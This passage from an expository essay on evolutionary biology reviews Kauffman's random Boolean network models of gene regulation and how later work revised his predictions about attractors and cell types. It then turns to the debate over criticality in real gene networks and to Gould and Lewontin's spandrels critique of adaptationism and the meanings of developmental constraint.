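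Derrida and Pomeau compared their predictions with earlier simulations of fixed networks. For K = 3 the simulated difference was 0.37, and for K = 5 it was 0.485, against a predicted 0.481. For K = 2 they predicted 0, but the simulations gave 0.113, with an uncertainty nearly as large. Slow convergence to 0 can explain much of that gap. The simulations compared the 24th state with the 25th, and the map for K = 2, starting from one half, is still at about 0.07 after 24 steps.

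Bias moves the boundary. If the entries are mostly 1s or mostly 0s, any two are less likely to differ, so a network can have more inputs per node and remain ordered. Networks with three inputs per node are critical if p is about 0.79. If p is 0.9, the slope for five inputs is 0.9, so even these networks are ordered.

In a critical network, a change to one node spreads on average to one other node, but most disturbances die out almost at once and a few travel far. Drossel shows that the number of disturbances affecting a total of s nodes falls off as s^(−3/2), so disturbances of 100 nodes are about 30 times rarer than disturbances of 10. Researchers later used much the same calculation to find a boundary between order and chaos in neural networks with random weights.

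The calculation does not give the number of attractors or their lengths. As Derrida and Pomeau point out, the annealed model has no repeating cycles, because its rules keep changing. So although a mathematical argument soon supported the boundary, Kauffman's claims about the number of attractors rested on simulations of networks small enough for the computers of the time.

### Attractors as cell types

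A network of genes can settle into one of a few repeating patterns, or attractors, and Kauffman interpreted each one as a type of cell. All the cells of a body share one network, as they share one genome, but they occupy different attractors. Differentiation, in which an unspecialised cell becomes a liver cell or a nerve cell, is then a jump from one attractor to another after a disturbance. According to the 1969 paper, random disturbances could move a network from any attractor directly to at most a few others. Similarly, switching off B in the three-node network moves it from 111 to the alternating pair. Real cells also change type along a limited number of routes, so the model matched them well qualitatively.

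In Kauffman's simulations of K = 2 networks, the average length of an attractor grew roughly as the square root of N. For 100,000 genes that is about 316 steps, or a little over five hours if a gene takes a minute to respond. In his 1969 paper, Kauffman compared such cycle lengths with the time cells take to divide. The duration of a step is a free parameter, but a chaotic network's cycles would be too long by so many orders of magnitude that no reasonable choice of duration could make them match.

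The more famous prediction concerns the number of attractors, which in the simulations also grew on average as the square root of N. Kauffman counted one or two cell types in bacteria, three in yeast, about a dozen in ferns and about 250 in humans, and reported that this number, too, rises as the square root of the number of genes. Biologists then thought humans had about 100,000 genes. The square root of that is 316, often given as 317, while the 1991 article gives the prediction as 370. Both figures are close to 250 for a model whose only biological detail is that each gene has two inputs.

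The fit was looser than the human figure suggests. If 250 cell types go with 100,000 genes, then under a strict square-root law yeast, with its three cell types, should have about 14 genes, but it has thousands. The count of cell types also depends partly on convention, because anatomists have to decide how different two cells must be to count as separate types. And the simulations were misleading, because the number of attractors in large K = 2 networks grows faster than any power of N, as *Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential* (2023) recounts.

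Stability is useful to a cell, so selection could account for it without any help from random networks. It is much harder to see why selection would make the number of cell types follow the square root of the number of genes. Kauffman asked whether selection had struggled for 600 million years to achieve this relation in bacteria, yeast, ferns and humans. If the relation had been real, spontaneous order would have explained something that selection apparently could not.

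### The argument from the ensemble

Kauffman set out the full theory in *The Origins of Order* (1993), which the 1991 article summarises. The book's central argument is about an ensemble, meaning all the networks that share a few stated features, such as the number of genes and inputs per gene.

Selection acts on a population of organisms, each with one network from the ensemble. Mutation alters the networks' connections and rules, which moves the population through the ensemble. If nearly all networks in the ensemble share some property, mutation will mostly produce networks that have it, and selection will have few alternatives to favour. Even if a network without the property would be fitter, mutation may destroy it faster than selection can preserve it. We should then expect organisms to have the property despite selection. In Kauffman's words, the order may lie so deep that "selection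 cannot avoid this order".

Kauffman's argument is a frequency-bias argument about networks. The wiring and rules correspond to the genotype, the network's behaviour corresponds to the phenotype, and the share of the ensemble that behaves in a given way is that phenotype's frequency. Shalizi infers that a network lacking a property common in the ensemble was probably engineered or selected to lack it. Finding a common property in a cell, however, is poor evidence that selection put it there.

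The argument depends on a claim about nearly all networks, which an average, such as Kauffman's square root, cannot establish. Drossel gives a short proof that networks with unbiased rules have on average exactly one single-state attractor, whatever K is. Each node keeps its present state at the next step with probability 1/2, so all N nodes do so with probability 2^(−N). There are 2^N network states, so on average one of them stays unchanged. But a small share of networks may have many such states while most have none, in which case the average describes hardly any of the networks.

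Even with a property that nearly every network has, the argument needs three further premises.

Whether a network with two inputs per gene is critical depends on which rules we allow. For two-input networks, Drossel gives the slope as 1 + β − δ, where β is the share of nodes whose output changes whenever either input does, and δ is the share with constant rules. If all 16 rules are equally likely, both shares are one eighth, the slope is exactly 1 and the networks are critical. But one might reasonably exclude the constant rules, since a gene that nothing can switch is hardly regulated. With the other 14 rules equally likely, the slope is 1.14 and the networks are chaotic. If we instead keep the constant rules and exclude the two fully responsive ones, the slope is 0.86 and the networks are ordered.

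Kauffman knew that there are many ensembles. Kauffman (2004) lists several, including networks whose genes act on different time scales, networks with continuous levels of activity and networks subject to random noise. He chose among ensembles on biological grounds. Real genes have few inputs and mostly canalizing rules, so the right ensemble consists of networks with those features, and most such networks are ordered.

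The difficulty with this answer is that real genes have already been through billions of years of selection. Kauffman attributed the few inputs to the specificity with which molecules bind, and the simple rules to the simplicity of the molecules. If he was right, the order comes from chemistry, without selection. But perhaps selection kept the inputs few and the rules canalizing because organisms with other networks were unstable and died. The ensemble would look exactly the same, but its order would come from selection. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know what kinds of connections and rules mutation produces before selection acts on them, and we can't learn that by simulating more random networks.

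Kauffman gave every network in the ensemble the same probability. In *Attractors of a Random Networked Dynamical System Have Something to Say about Life*, Jain traces this practice to statistical mechanics, which treats all microscopic states of an isolated gas that have the same energy as equally probable. Jain calls that assumption an acknowledgement of ignorance. It has succeeded because averages computed from it agree with experiment. In the 1950s the physicist Eugene Wigner similarly used random matrices in place of equations for atomic nuclei that were too hard to solve, and got the spacing of energy levels right.

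So equal weights can work even when nobody can justify them in advance. But genomes differ from gases in a way that matters here. Evolution modifies existing networks, often by duplicating a gene together with some of its connections, so organisms may still have networks that are unusual for the ensemble because their ancestors did. Successful predictions would be a good reason to set this worry aside, so the square-root prediction mattered all the more.

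**The strength of selection.** For a population that has had time to wander over the whole ensemble, the formula from Manrubia and colleagues gives the advantage that selection needs to favour rare networks. Suppose that only one network in a million lacks some property, and that the effective population size is 10,000. If lacking the property gives a fitness advantage of 0.07 percent, the population is as likely to lack it as to have it. If only one network in 10^100 lacks it, the necessary advantage is still only 1.2 percent. By this measure, selection can remove a property even if nearly all networks have it. But a real population would never come across one network in 10^100 by wandering, unless a series of ever fitter networks led to it.

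Kauffman's argument is more persuasive when the difficulty is keeping a rare network. Suppose a useful but unusual behaviour depends on L connections, and mutation breaks each of them with probability u per generation. A parent passes on all L intact with probability (1 − u)^L, or about e^(−uL). In a large population, the behaviour can persist only if its advantage s makes up for this loss, so that (1 + s)e^(−uL) is at least 1. If u is 1 in 100,000, a behaviour that depends on 100 connections needs an advantage of 0.1 percent. With 10,000 connections it needs 10.5 percent, and with 100,000 it needs 172 percent.

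Selection therefore has little power over features that depend on the whole of a very large network, such as whether disturbances spread through it, and much more over features that depend on a few connections. The calculation depends on how easily mutation destroys a behaviour, not on how many networks in the ensemble show it. A behaviour can be rare in the ensemble and still be hard to destroy once an organism has it.

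### Chaos, Darwin and the philosophers

By 1991 Kauffman was also claiming that living systems evolve to "the edge of chaos", the narrow zone between the ordered and chaotic regimes. He reasoned that in a chaotic network a small mutation to the wiring changes the behaviour of the whole network, so useful changes cannot accumulate. Deep in the ordered regime such a mutation does almost nothing, so adaptation is slow. In his view, networks near the boundary avoid both problems. He also reported simulations in which networks played games against one another, mutated, and moved to the boundary under selection.

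This is in tension with order for free. Kauffman describes the boundary zone as razor-thin and says that networks assembled at random will lie on one side of it or the other. If cells are at the boundary, selection has therefore achieved a rare property, and a count of random networks would be evidence against it. Both claims can be true if most networks are ordered and selection then moves them towards the boundary. But they need different evidence, and stable cells by themselves support only order for free.

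Kauffman's account of selection also became milder over the years, at least in tone. Kauffman (1983), in *Filling Some Epistemological Gaps*, held that selection prunes the possibilities but "cannot generate biological order", whose ultimate sources must lie in self-organisation. That is too strong. The fly's stripe 2 enhancer, with its activators and its repressors on either side, is a form of order, and repeated selection among small variations is a good explanation of how it could arise. In *Order for Free* he denied wanting to show that Darwin was mistaken: "I don't think he was wrong at all." He wrote that natural selection was a major force in evolution, but that some of the order in organisms came from their building blocks. Biology lacked a theory of how selection acts on systems that are already orderly, and he did not claim to have one.

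In *Form and Order in Evolutionary Biology* (1991), the philosophers of biology Richard Burian and Robert Richardson assessed Kauffman's theory while *The Origins of Order* was still in manuscript. They credited him with a formal framework for asking precise questions about how self-organisation limits selection, but were less sure how far a formal approach can explain what is distinctively biological. Their main question was how generic constraints, which hold across a whole ensemble, relate to local ones. By local constraints they meant the materials organisms are made of, the accidental features of a lineage's body plan, and the particular course that adaptation has taken. They wrote, "We offer no answer to this large question".

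If almost every network with few inputs per gene has a handful of stable attractors, that would help to explain why an animal has distinct cell types at all. But it would not explain why one of those types makes haemoglobin, or why a vertebrate's limb has the bones it has. To explain those, we need to know which network the animal's ancestors had, and Kauffman's ensemble of random networks leaves this out by design.

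## What became of the random-network predictions, 2002 to 2026

In 2002 Kauffman withdrew the square-root law. Socolar and Kauffman, in *Scaling in Ordered and Critical Random Boolean Networks*, found that the median number of attractors in critical networks with two inputs per node grows faster than linearly with the number of nodes, N, at least up to N = 1,200. They wrote that this superseded "an old claim by one of us".

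They counted attractors by starting each network from random states, running it until it repeated itself and recording the attractor it had reached. They moved on to the next network after 1,000 starts in a row found nothing new. This procedure can miss attractors but can't overcount them, so the true median is at least as high as the one they measured. The faster growth appeared only above about 500 nodes, so studies of smaller networks could easily have missed it.

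The reported growth rate also depended on how many random starts researchers used per network. Samuelsson and Troein (2003), in *The Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks*, repeated the count with different numbers of starts. With 100 starts, the number of attractors closely followed the square root of N in networks of up to about 10,000 nodes. With more starts, it grew more steeply. Kauffman's 1969 simulations had used at most 200 starts per network, and a later study that used 1,000 had reported growth in proportion to N.

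### Why random starts miss attractors

The chance that a random start leads to a given attractor is the share of all states that lie in its basin. If a network has a few large basins and many tiny ones, random starts will keep leading to the same few attractors.

In an example network of 20 nodes, each node has two inputs. Ten nodes form a ring, and each of them is on only if both it and the node before it were on at the previous step. Each of the other ten takes input from itself and one ring node, and is likewise on only if both were on.

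If any ring node is off at the start, the next one goes off a step later, and so on until the whole ring is off and has switched off the other ten nodes. This happens from 1,047,552 of the 1,048,576 possible states, or 99.9 percent. If all ten ring nodes are on at the start, they stay on, and the other ten nodes keep whatever pattern they had. Each of the 1,024 possible patterns gives an attractor whose basin is a single state.

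The network therefore has 1,025 attractors, but in about nine cases out of ten, 100 random starts will find only one of them. 1,000 starts will find about two on average. Finding them all this way would take nearly 8 million starts on average, which is more work than checking every state.

This network is contrived, but Samuelsson and Troein note that most basins in Kauffman's model can also be small and very hard to find by random sampling.

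Attractors that almost no starting state leads to may still matter to a biologist. An embryo's cells descend from a fertilised egg in one particular state, not a random one, so they may reach attractors that hardly any random start would find. One could argue that Kauffman had measured the more useful quantity, the number of attractors that a cell is likely to find, but that number depends on the number of tries, and nothing in biology corresponds to 100 tries. Anyone who makes a frequency-bias argument has to say whether they mean a count of outcomes or a share of starting states.

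### A proof for two inputs per node

Samuelsson and Troein also avoided sampling by calculating the average number of cycles of each length L over all networks with two inputs per node.

For L = 1, there is exactly one single-state attractor on average, as Drossel's short proof also shows. For longer cycles, Samuelsson and Troein treated each node's history over L steps as a single state. The network runs through a cycle of length L if its rules turn every node's history into the same history shifted by one step. This makes a cycle mathematically similar to a single unchanging state, except that each node has many possible histories instead of two possible states.

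For large N, the average number of cycles of length L is proportional to N^γ, where γ depends on L. It is 1/3 for cycles of length 2 or 3, 1 for lengths 4 and 5, 7/3 for length 6 and 3 for length 7. If L is a prime number greater than 2, then

γ = (2^(L−1) − 1)/(3L),

which gives 31 for L = 11. So whatever power of N someone proposes for the total, there is a cycle length whose cycles alone will eventually exceed it. The average number of attractors grows faster than any power of N.

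Socolar and Kauffman estimated that random networks show their true large-size behaviour only above a million nodes, while real cells have on the order of 10,000 genes. The proof rules out a square-root law for the average number of attractors in large networks, but it doesn't establish how many attractors a network the size of a genome should have.

### Loops, and an average that describes almost no network

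Mathematicians know the growth rate exactly for critical networks with one input per node. In these networks every node copies or inverts its input. If we follow the inputs backwards from any node, we eventually enter a loop, so the network consists of loops with trees branching off them. Nodes in the trees only pass on what happens in the loops, so the loops alone determine the attractors.

In a loop of 19 nodes that each copy the one before, the pattern of "on" and "off" rotates. Two patterns, all on and all off, never change. The other 524,286 patterns each return after 19 steps, so they form 27,594 cycles, and the loop has 27,596 attractors in total. *Number and length of attractors in a critical Kauffman model*, by Drossel, Mihaljev and Greil, gives the general formula for such a loop, which has (2^l − 2)/l + 2 attractors if its length l is prime.

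If m nodes of a network lie in loops, the loops have 2^m possible patterns, and each pattern belongs to exactly one attractor. The network therefore has at most 2^m attractors, and at least 2^m divided by the length of the longest possible cycle. *Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential* calculates the exact probability that m of the N nodes lie in loops and uses it to average both bounds. The length of the longest cycle grows so much more slowly than 2^m that both averages grow at the same exponential rate, as (2/√e)^N, or about 1.213^N.

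Earlier proofs had established only much slower growth, with the number of attractors increasing at least as fast as an exponential of √N. They used the average number of nodes in loops, which is about 1.25√N. But if m is the number of nodes in loops in a given network, the average of 2^m can be vastly larger than 2 raised to the average of m.

When N = 1,000, half of all networks have at most 37 nodes in loops, and therefore at most 2^37 (about 137 billion) attractors. The average number of attractors over all networks is more than 10^79. About half of this average comes from networks with 500 or more nodes in loops, although only about 3 networks in 10^67 have that many. These rare networks contribute so much because even one with 500 nodes in loops has about 10^150 loop patterns.

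Attractor lengths behave in the same way. In *Permutation theory governs attractors of critical Boolean networks with connectivity one*, Bavisetty, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a network's longest attractor is either the least common multiple of its loop lengths or twice that (loops of 3 and 4 nodes, for example, return together after 12 steps). They found that the longest attractor of a typical network grows roughly as e^((ln N)²/8), which is slower than an exponential of any positive power of N. The average over networks grows roughly as an exponential of the cube root of N, again because of a few extraordinary networks. An estimate of such an average from a random sample of networks will probably be much too low, even if it includes every attractor of every network in the sample.

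Kauffman's own networks have two inputs per node rather than one, but Drossel showed in *On the number of attractors in random Boolean networks* that the two cases are closely related. In a large critical network with two inputs per node, nearly all nodes freeze. The number that keep changing grows only as N^(2/3), and most of these have one frozen input, so they effectively have a single input. An exponential law for two inputs is therefore a good guess, but nobody had proved it by August 2026, when Bavisetty and colleagues wrote that only a lower bound was known for the number of attractors in the two-input case.

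Drossel, Mihaljev and Greil had already concluded in their paper on loops that the attractors are "too long and too many to represent cellular differentiation". They suspected that the cause was the model's biologically unrealistic assumption that all genes update at the same instant.

### Random timing removes most attractors

In the loop of 19 nodes, patterns survive only because all the nodes copy their neighbours simultaneously. If the nodes instead update one at a time in random order, each change lengthens one run of identical states and shortens another. Runs sometimes vanish and new ones never form, so the loop eventually ends up all on or all off. Random timing therefore reduces its 27,596 attractors to two.

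Whole networks behave similarly. With random updating, the average number of attractors in critical networks with two inputs per node grows no faster than N^(ln 4), or about N^1.39, so power-law growth is possible after all.

Rozum, Gómez Tejeda Zañudo and colleagues (2020), in *Parity and time-reversal elucidate both decision-making in empirical models and attractor scaling*, measured how the number of attractors grows with network size in more than 10,000 random networks of up to 4,096 nodes. Their program looks for groups of nodes that hold one another in fixed states, locks one group in place, simplifies the rest of the network and repeats the search. Without relying on random starts, it gave exact counts for more than 96 percent of the networks and bounds for nearly all the others. The average number of attractors grew as N to the power 0.12, where N is the number of nodes, with a standard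 error of 0.05 on the exponent. Networks of about 4,000 nodes had about four attractors on average.

So with random timing, the model has too few attractors rather than too many. Humans have about 20,000 genes, not the 100,000 that biologists assumed when Kauffman made his prediction. With an exponent of 0.12, increasing the number of genes from 4,000 to 20,000 raises the expected number of attractors only from about four to about five, whereas Kauffman counted some 250 human cell types.

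The original square-root formula does not fit well either, because it predicts about 141 cell types for 20,000 genes. Rozum and colleagues cite an estimate that, across organisms, the number of cell types rises as the number of genes to the power 0.70. By that estimate, an organism with five times as many genes would have about three times as many cell types. The square-root formula predicts a little over twice as many, and the randomly updated networks predict only about 1.2 times as many.

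Rozum and colleagues suggest three explanations for the gap. Cells may depend on well-timed gene activity, which random updating destroys. Networks with more realistic rules may have more attractors. Or gene networks may have evolved to have more attractors than random ones do. If so, selection would have moved the number of cell types well away from what is typical of random networks, the opposite of what Kauffman had argued.

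### Are real gene networks critical?

Kauffman's claim about the edge of chaos does not depend on the number of attractors. Testing it requires knowing both the wiring of real gene networks and their rules, and biologists learned much of the wiring first. *Critical Dynamics in Genetic Regulatory Networks* (2008) used random rules in its simulations because nearly all the rules were still unknown for the two bacteria and the yeast it studied. Such simulations can show how real wiring behaves with random rules, but not whether the real rules are unusual.

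More recent surveys use Boolean models that specialists built by hand, usually of one process in one kind of cell. Kadelka, Butrie and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles*, collected 122 of these, mostly of animals, and excluded models whose rules came from an algorithm. The models have 5,112 genes in total, with a median of 23 per model. Of their rules, 94.4 percent are nested canalizing, which means that one input can fix the output by itself, and if it does not, another input can, and so on until none are left. Suppose that either of two proteins, X and Y, can switch a gene on unless a repressor, Z, is present. If Z is present, the gene is off. If Z is absent and X is present, the gene is on. If both are absent, the gene is on only when Y is present.

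Kauffman had expected real genes to follow canalizing rules, and this is much better evidence than he had. We would not expect it if the rules were random, because only 736 of the 65,536 possible rules with four inputs, about 1 percent, are nested canalizing.

These rules also make networks more stable. Each input of a rule has some chance of changing the output when it is flipped. The sum of these chances for each rule, averaged over all the genes, is the factor by which a small disturbance grows in one step, the same slope that Derrida and Pomeau calculated. Suppose all inputs are equally likely to be on or off. In the example, flipping Z changes the output if X or Y is present, which has a chance of 3/4. Flipping X changes it only if Y and Z are both absent, and flipping Y only if X and Z are both absent, each with a chance of 1/4. The sum is 1.25. For a gene that needs all three of its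 inputs to be on, each flip has a 1/4 chance of changing the output, so the sum is 0.75.

Every nested canalizing rule with three inputs has one of these two sums. If both types are equally common, the average is exactly 1, compared with 1.5 for random three-input rules. The average stays at 1 for any number of inputs if all types are equally common. So a gene can have many inputs without making its network chaotic.

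In the models that Kadelka and colleagues examined, the average sum was 1.0014, almost exactly at the boundary between order and chaos. They took this as strong evidence for Kauffman's hypothesis.

Park, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Models of Cell Processes are Far from the Edge of Chaos*, had already reached the opposite conclusion from 72 models of the same kind. One of their objections concerns the external signals, such as a hormone or the temperature, that many of the models include. Suppose that every gene in a model turns on only if one other gene and one external signal are both on. Flipping either input changes the output half the time, so the sum is 1 and the model looks critical. But if one gene flips, only half a gene changes on average at the next step. The other half of the sum comes from external signals, which no gene in the model can flip.

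Park and colleagues also objected that a disturbance that spreads at the first step may still die out later, because the slope reliably indicates long-run behavior only in very large random networks. When they simulated the models for thousands of steps, disturbances that began inside the network usually died out, and those that persisted often had little effect on the cell's phenotype.

The two sides have moved closer together, at least on external signals. Kadelka (2026), in *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, accepts that these signals inflated the earlier figures and that most models move towards the ordered regime when researchers account for them properly. The case for order is now stronger than the case for criticality, at least for individual processes within a cell. Whole cells could still be critical if connecting many ordered modules makes disturbances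 spread further, a possibility that Park and colleagues leave open. Experimenters can look for this by deleting a gene and counting how many others change, but a deletion is permanent and therefore a harsher test than the brief flip that the slope describes.

All these surveys rely on models written by people, which can introduce bias. A biologist who describes a gene as "on if X or Y is present, unless Z blocks it" has already written a nested canalizing rule, whether or not the gene is that simple. Kadelka adds that researchers may be more likely to publish models with interesting properties, and that some assume nested canalizing rules when they infer a network from limited data. The 94.4 percent figure is so far above chance that bias is unlikely to explain all of it, but the true share could be much lower.

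If real networks are ordered, that is another reason to give up a law connecting the number of genes with the number of cell types. Socolar and Kauffman found that the median number of attractors in ordered networks levels off as the network grows, so adding genes would not keep adding cell types. For networks with two inputs per node, they calculated a median of 14 attractors when each rule entry is 1 with probability 0.6, and 3 when the probability is 0.7.

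### Stability without fine design

Kauffman's more general claim, that a network can be stable even if nothing arranged its connections, has held up much better. If we wire genes at random and give each a random nested canalizing rule, a small disturbance should not grow, however many inputs the genes have. If the rules are biased towards the less sensitive types, as they are in the models that Kadelka and colleagues collected, disturbances should shrink. These predictions do not depend on the number of attractors, so the failure of the square-root law does not affect them.

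Kadelka reports that canalizing rules make two nearly identical states more likely to lead to the same attractor, but that this effect is weaker for the attractors themselves than for the states on the way to them. Kauffman's cell types were attractors, so this is not quite the stability he needed. Canalizing rules tend to favour one output over the other, which crowds the attractors into similar parts of the state space and makes a small disturbance more likely to move the network from one attractor to another. If cells work like this, development would be more robust than the finished cell types.

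It also remains unclear whether chemistry or selection made the rules of real genes so simple. Kadelka allows for both, and suggests two ways selection could have done it. Organisms with robust development may have survived better, or networks that hide the effects of most mutations may have adapted faster when conditions changed.

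## Spandrels and the dispute over explaining traits by selection, from 1979

Kauffman argued that selection might be unable to remove an order that nearly all networks share. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Gould and the population geneticist Richard Lewontin made a different case against adaptationism. They argued that when selection builds one feature, other features may have to come with it, and that biologists who study one of these extras by itself tend to invent a purpose for it. Both still regarded selection as the most important mechanism of evolution.

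Gould (1995), in *The Pattern of Life's History*, recalls that the Royal Society invited Lewontin to be the one dissenting speaker at a 1978 symposium on adaptation. Gould says he wrote nearly all of the paper and delivered it. Arthur Cain, who summed up the meeting, accused Gould and Lewontin of rejecting adaptation because they disliked the politics of sociobiology, which explains social behaviour by natural selection.

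### The corners under the dome

The central dome of St Mark's in Venice stands on four round arches that meet at right angles, which leaves four tapering triangular spaces between the arches and the dome. Gould and Lewontin called these spaces spandrels. (Architects call them pendentives, as *The spandrels of San Marco or rather the pendentives* explains.) Each contains a mosaic of an evangelist, and below him a man representing a biblical river pours water into the narrowing space at his feet. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces to hold them.

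But the spaces came before their decoration. Seen from above, the dome is a circle inside a square and covers π/4, or about 79 percent, of the square. The other 21 percent lies in the four corners, whatever decorates them. Gould and Lewontin compared biologists who mistake such by-products for adaptations to Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who held that noses were made to carry spectacles.

A spandrel is therefore a necessary side effect of something else. Any building with a round dome on four arches has spandrels, but this does not show how many buildings have such domes. Likewise, calling a trait a spandrel does not show how many genotypes produce it. Suppose that in the ten-bit example every organism with the rare phenotype B has a white spot, and no other organism does. If selection spreads B through the whole population, every member will have the spot, although only 2 of the 1,024 genotypes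 produce it. So a by-product can be universal in a species and very rare among the possible genotypes, and the same could be true of a by-product in a trained neural network. The count that a frequency-bias argument requires cannot establish that something is a spandrel, because that requires a reason why one feature cannot occur without the other.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the architects could have bridged each corner with a small arch, called a squinch, or with stepped brackets of masonry. He thought they chose pendentives, which are smooth curved triangles, because these were good surfaces for mosaics.

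This is a good objection to the example as Gould and Lewontin put it, because geometry doesn't force anyone to build a pendentive. But every round dome on a square base leaves corners to fill, so geometry explains why something is there, and the mosaics may explain why it is a pendentive rather than a squinch. Anyone who calls a trait a by-product should therefore say what else development could have put in its place.

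Gould later claimed much more for spandrels. With the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba he coined "exaptation" for a useful feature that did not evolve by selection for its present use, and in the 1995 account he suggested that most of what the human brain does is probably a spandrel. Reading is a convincing case, since people had large brains long before they had writing. But to show that most of the brain's abilities are spandrels, one would have to examine them and find out which ones selection favoured, and the example of St Mark's does not help with that.

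### When one story fails

Gould and Lewontin's second complaint was that when one adaptive explanation of a trait fails, biologists usually replace it with another without considering that the trait may not be an adaptation.

Their best example is David Barash's 1976 experiment on mountain bluebirds. Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident males were away. He repeated this at ten-day intervals, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. On the first occasion, the returning males attacked the model and, to a lesser extent, their own mates. They were much less aggressive on the later two. Barash argued that males are more aggressive before the eggs are laid because that is when they have most to lose from a rival. But the males may simply have recognised the model and learned that it was harmless. Barash could have tested this by showing some males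 the model for the first time after laying, but he did not.

Two years later Morton and colleagues repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and found no male aggression towards mates at any stage. They suggested that replacement females might be scarce in their species and common in Barash's, so that only his males could easily replace a mate they drove away. They did not conclude that Barash had been wrong. Their explanation made both results consistent with evolutionary theory, and they presumed that the results of any careful study would be consistent with it too. Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory is if it cannot fail in a careful study.

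Many readers took this as a charge that adaptationism is unfalsifiable. The philosopher Amundson, in *Two Concepts of Constraint* (1994), reads it more exactly, as the charge that biologists reject particular adaptive hypotheses but seem never to reject the belief that the trait is an adaptation of some kind.

In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), Ernst Mayr, a leading twentieth-century evolutionary biologist, defended the practice of explaining traits by selection. He argued that asking what a structure is for has been very productive. Asking why veins have valves, for example, helped William Harvey discover the circulation of the blood. Mayr also argued that nobody can prove directly that a trait arose by chance, so biologists should try the possible selective explanations first and attribute the trait to chance only when all of them have failed. On this view, replacing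 one failed selective explanation with another is ordinary science.

Mayr was right that a biologist may start with function, but it is hard to know when to stop, because one can always propose another adaptive hypothesis. Unlike an appeal to chance, a by-product hypothesis makes predictions of its own. Gould and Lewontin suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* had tiny front legs because its head and hind legs had grown large, and growth in one part of the body affected the others. Palaeontologists can check this by comparing the proportions of related dinosaurs, without first refuting every possible use for small front legs.

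Biologists who build optimality models offered a different defence. As Amundson describes, the models in David Stephens and John Krebs's *Foraging Theory* (1986) have three parts: the choice an animal faces, the currency for judging its options (such as energy gained per second), and the constraints on what it can do. If the animal does worse than the model predicts, the researcher looks for a constraint that the model left out.

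Suppose that in every 100 seconds of searching a bird finds ten rich food items and ten poor ones. A rich item gives 10 units of energy and takes 5 seconds to eat, and a poor one gives 2 units and takes 4 seconds. If the bird eats only the rich items, it gains 100 units in 150 seconds, or 0.67 per second. If it eats everything, it gains 120 units in 190 seconds, or 0.63 per second. It should therefore ignore the poor items.

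If real birds eat both, perhaps they can't tell the two apart at a glance. With 1 second of inspection for each of the 20 items, a choosy bird gains its 100 units in 170 seconds, or 0.59 per second, so eating everything is now better. The new constraint makes the model fit the birds' behaviour, and it can be tested. Eating everything is better only if inspection takes longer than about 0.42 seconds per item, and an experimenter can measure how long it takes. This is a good answer to the complaint about stories only if someone does measure it, because an untested inspection time is just another story.

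### The alternatives

Gould and Lewontin listed five alternatives to the idea that selection shaped a trait for its present use.

The first is that there was no selection for the trait at all. Drift can fix even a harmful variant if selection against it is weak enough for the size of the population. If many genes affect a trait such as shape, selection on each of them may well be that weak.

The second is correlated growth. Among adults of one warm-blooded species, brain size is typically proportional to body size raised to a power between 0.2 and 0.4. Biologists, including one of the two authors, had tried to find an adaptive reason for this. But Russell Lande used breeding experiments on mice to show that selection on body size alone gives a power of 0.35, so that doubling the body enlarges the brain by about 27 percent. The brain size therefore needs no adaptive explanation of its own.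 Gould and Lewontin did not extend the argument to comparisons between species, where the power is about 0.66 in all the major groups of vertebrates, because they thought this regularity was too widespread to have any cause other than selection.

Third, selection and adaptation can each occur without the other. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread even if food is so limited that no more young survive than before. Conversely, a coral may suit the local current because the current shaped it as it grew, with no genetic change.

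Fourth, selection may favour a result without favouring one way of reaching it over another. *Cerion* land snails on windy Bahamian coasts tend to have white, thick, squat shells. They can develop whiteness in two ways, thickness in two and squatness in three, and populations show all 12 combinations. Selection can explain these shells, but probably only history can explain why a given island has one combination rather than another.

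The last of the five is the spandrel itself, a part that is present for other reasons and is put to use later.

Gould and Lewontin thought that correlated growth and spandrels limit how a whole body plan can evolve. They rejected the old continental view that an unknown internal force builds body plans, which they considered close to mysticism. They preferred a version in which selection may drive every change, but the parts of a body depend on each other so much that the limits on change are more interesting than the selection. They gave early development as the strongest case, because an error there upsets everything that follows.

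This was the boldest part of the paper and had the least evidence. Early development can change a good deal. *Tribolium* beetles and fruit flies, for example, form their segments in different ways. Biologists have to find out case by case whether development restricts a particular change, and they first need to agree on what "constraint" means.

### Two meanings of "constraint"

In 1985 nine biologists and philosophers published what became the standard definition of a developmental constraint. The lead author was John Maynard Smith, known for work on optimality and evolutionary games, and the others included Kauffman and Raup. They defined it as "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes or a limitation on phenotypic variability" caused by the developmental system. The definition, which does not mention fitness, covers both a tendency to produce some variants more readily than others,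 which many biologists now call developmental bias, and the more extreme case in which development almost never produces some variants.

Amundson noticed that many evolutionary biologists defined "constraint" in terms of fitness. To Stephens and Krebs, a constraint was something that keeps an animal from doing better, identified by comparing the animal with an optimal design. Amundson called this a constraint on adaptation. Developmental biologists meant a constraint on form, a limit on the shapes an embryo can produce, whether or not any of the missing shapes would have been better.

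The arrangement of leaves on a stem shows the difference clearly. In many plants the leaves follow a spiral described by a fraction such as 3/5, meaning that five leaves take three turns of the stem and the sixth stands directly above the first. The numbers nearly always come from the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before). As the numbers get larger, the angle between successive leaves approaches 137.5 degrees. At exactly that angle no leaf would ever stand directly above another, and the American mathematician Chauncey Wright, an early supporter of Darwin, proposed that the arrangement keeps leaves out of one another's shade. D'Arcy Thompson disagreed, pointing out that the low fractions, which put leaves above one another most often, are the most common, and that infinitely many other angles would avoid overlap just as well.

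In 1988 Karl Niklas used computer simulations to test how much the leaf pattern affects the light a plant catches. Some patterns caught less light than others, but a plant could make up the loss by changing the tilt of its leaves or the distance between them. Niklas concluded that the pattern was not a developmental constraint in the strict sense. In 1977 Graeme Mitchison had asked how the pattern arises. He assumed that the growing tip and the existing leaves release a substance that prevents new leaves from forming nearby, and that each new leaf forms at the first place below the tip where the concentration is low enough. Fibonacci spirals follow from these assumptions, and also from many other rules for spacing leaves. How large the Fibonacci numbers become depends on how much the growing tip widens.

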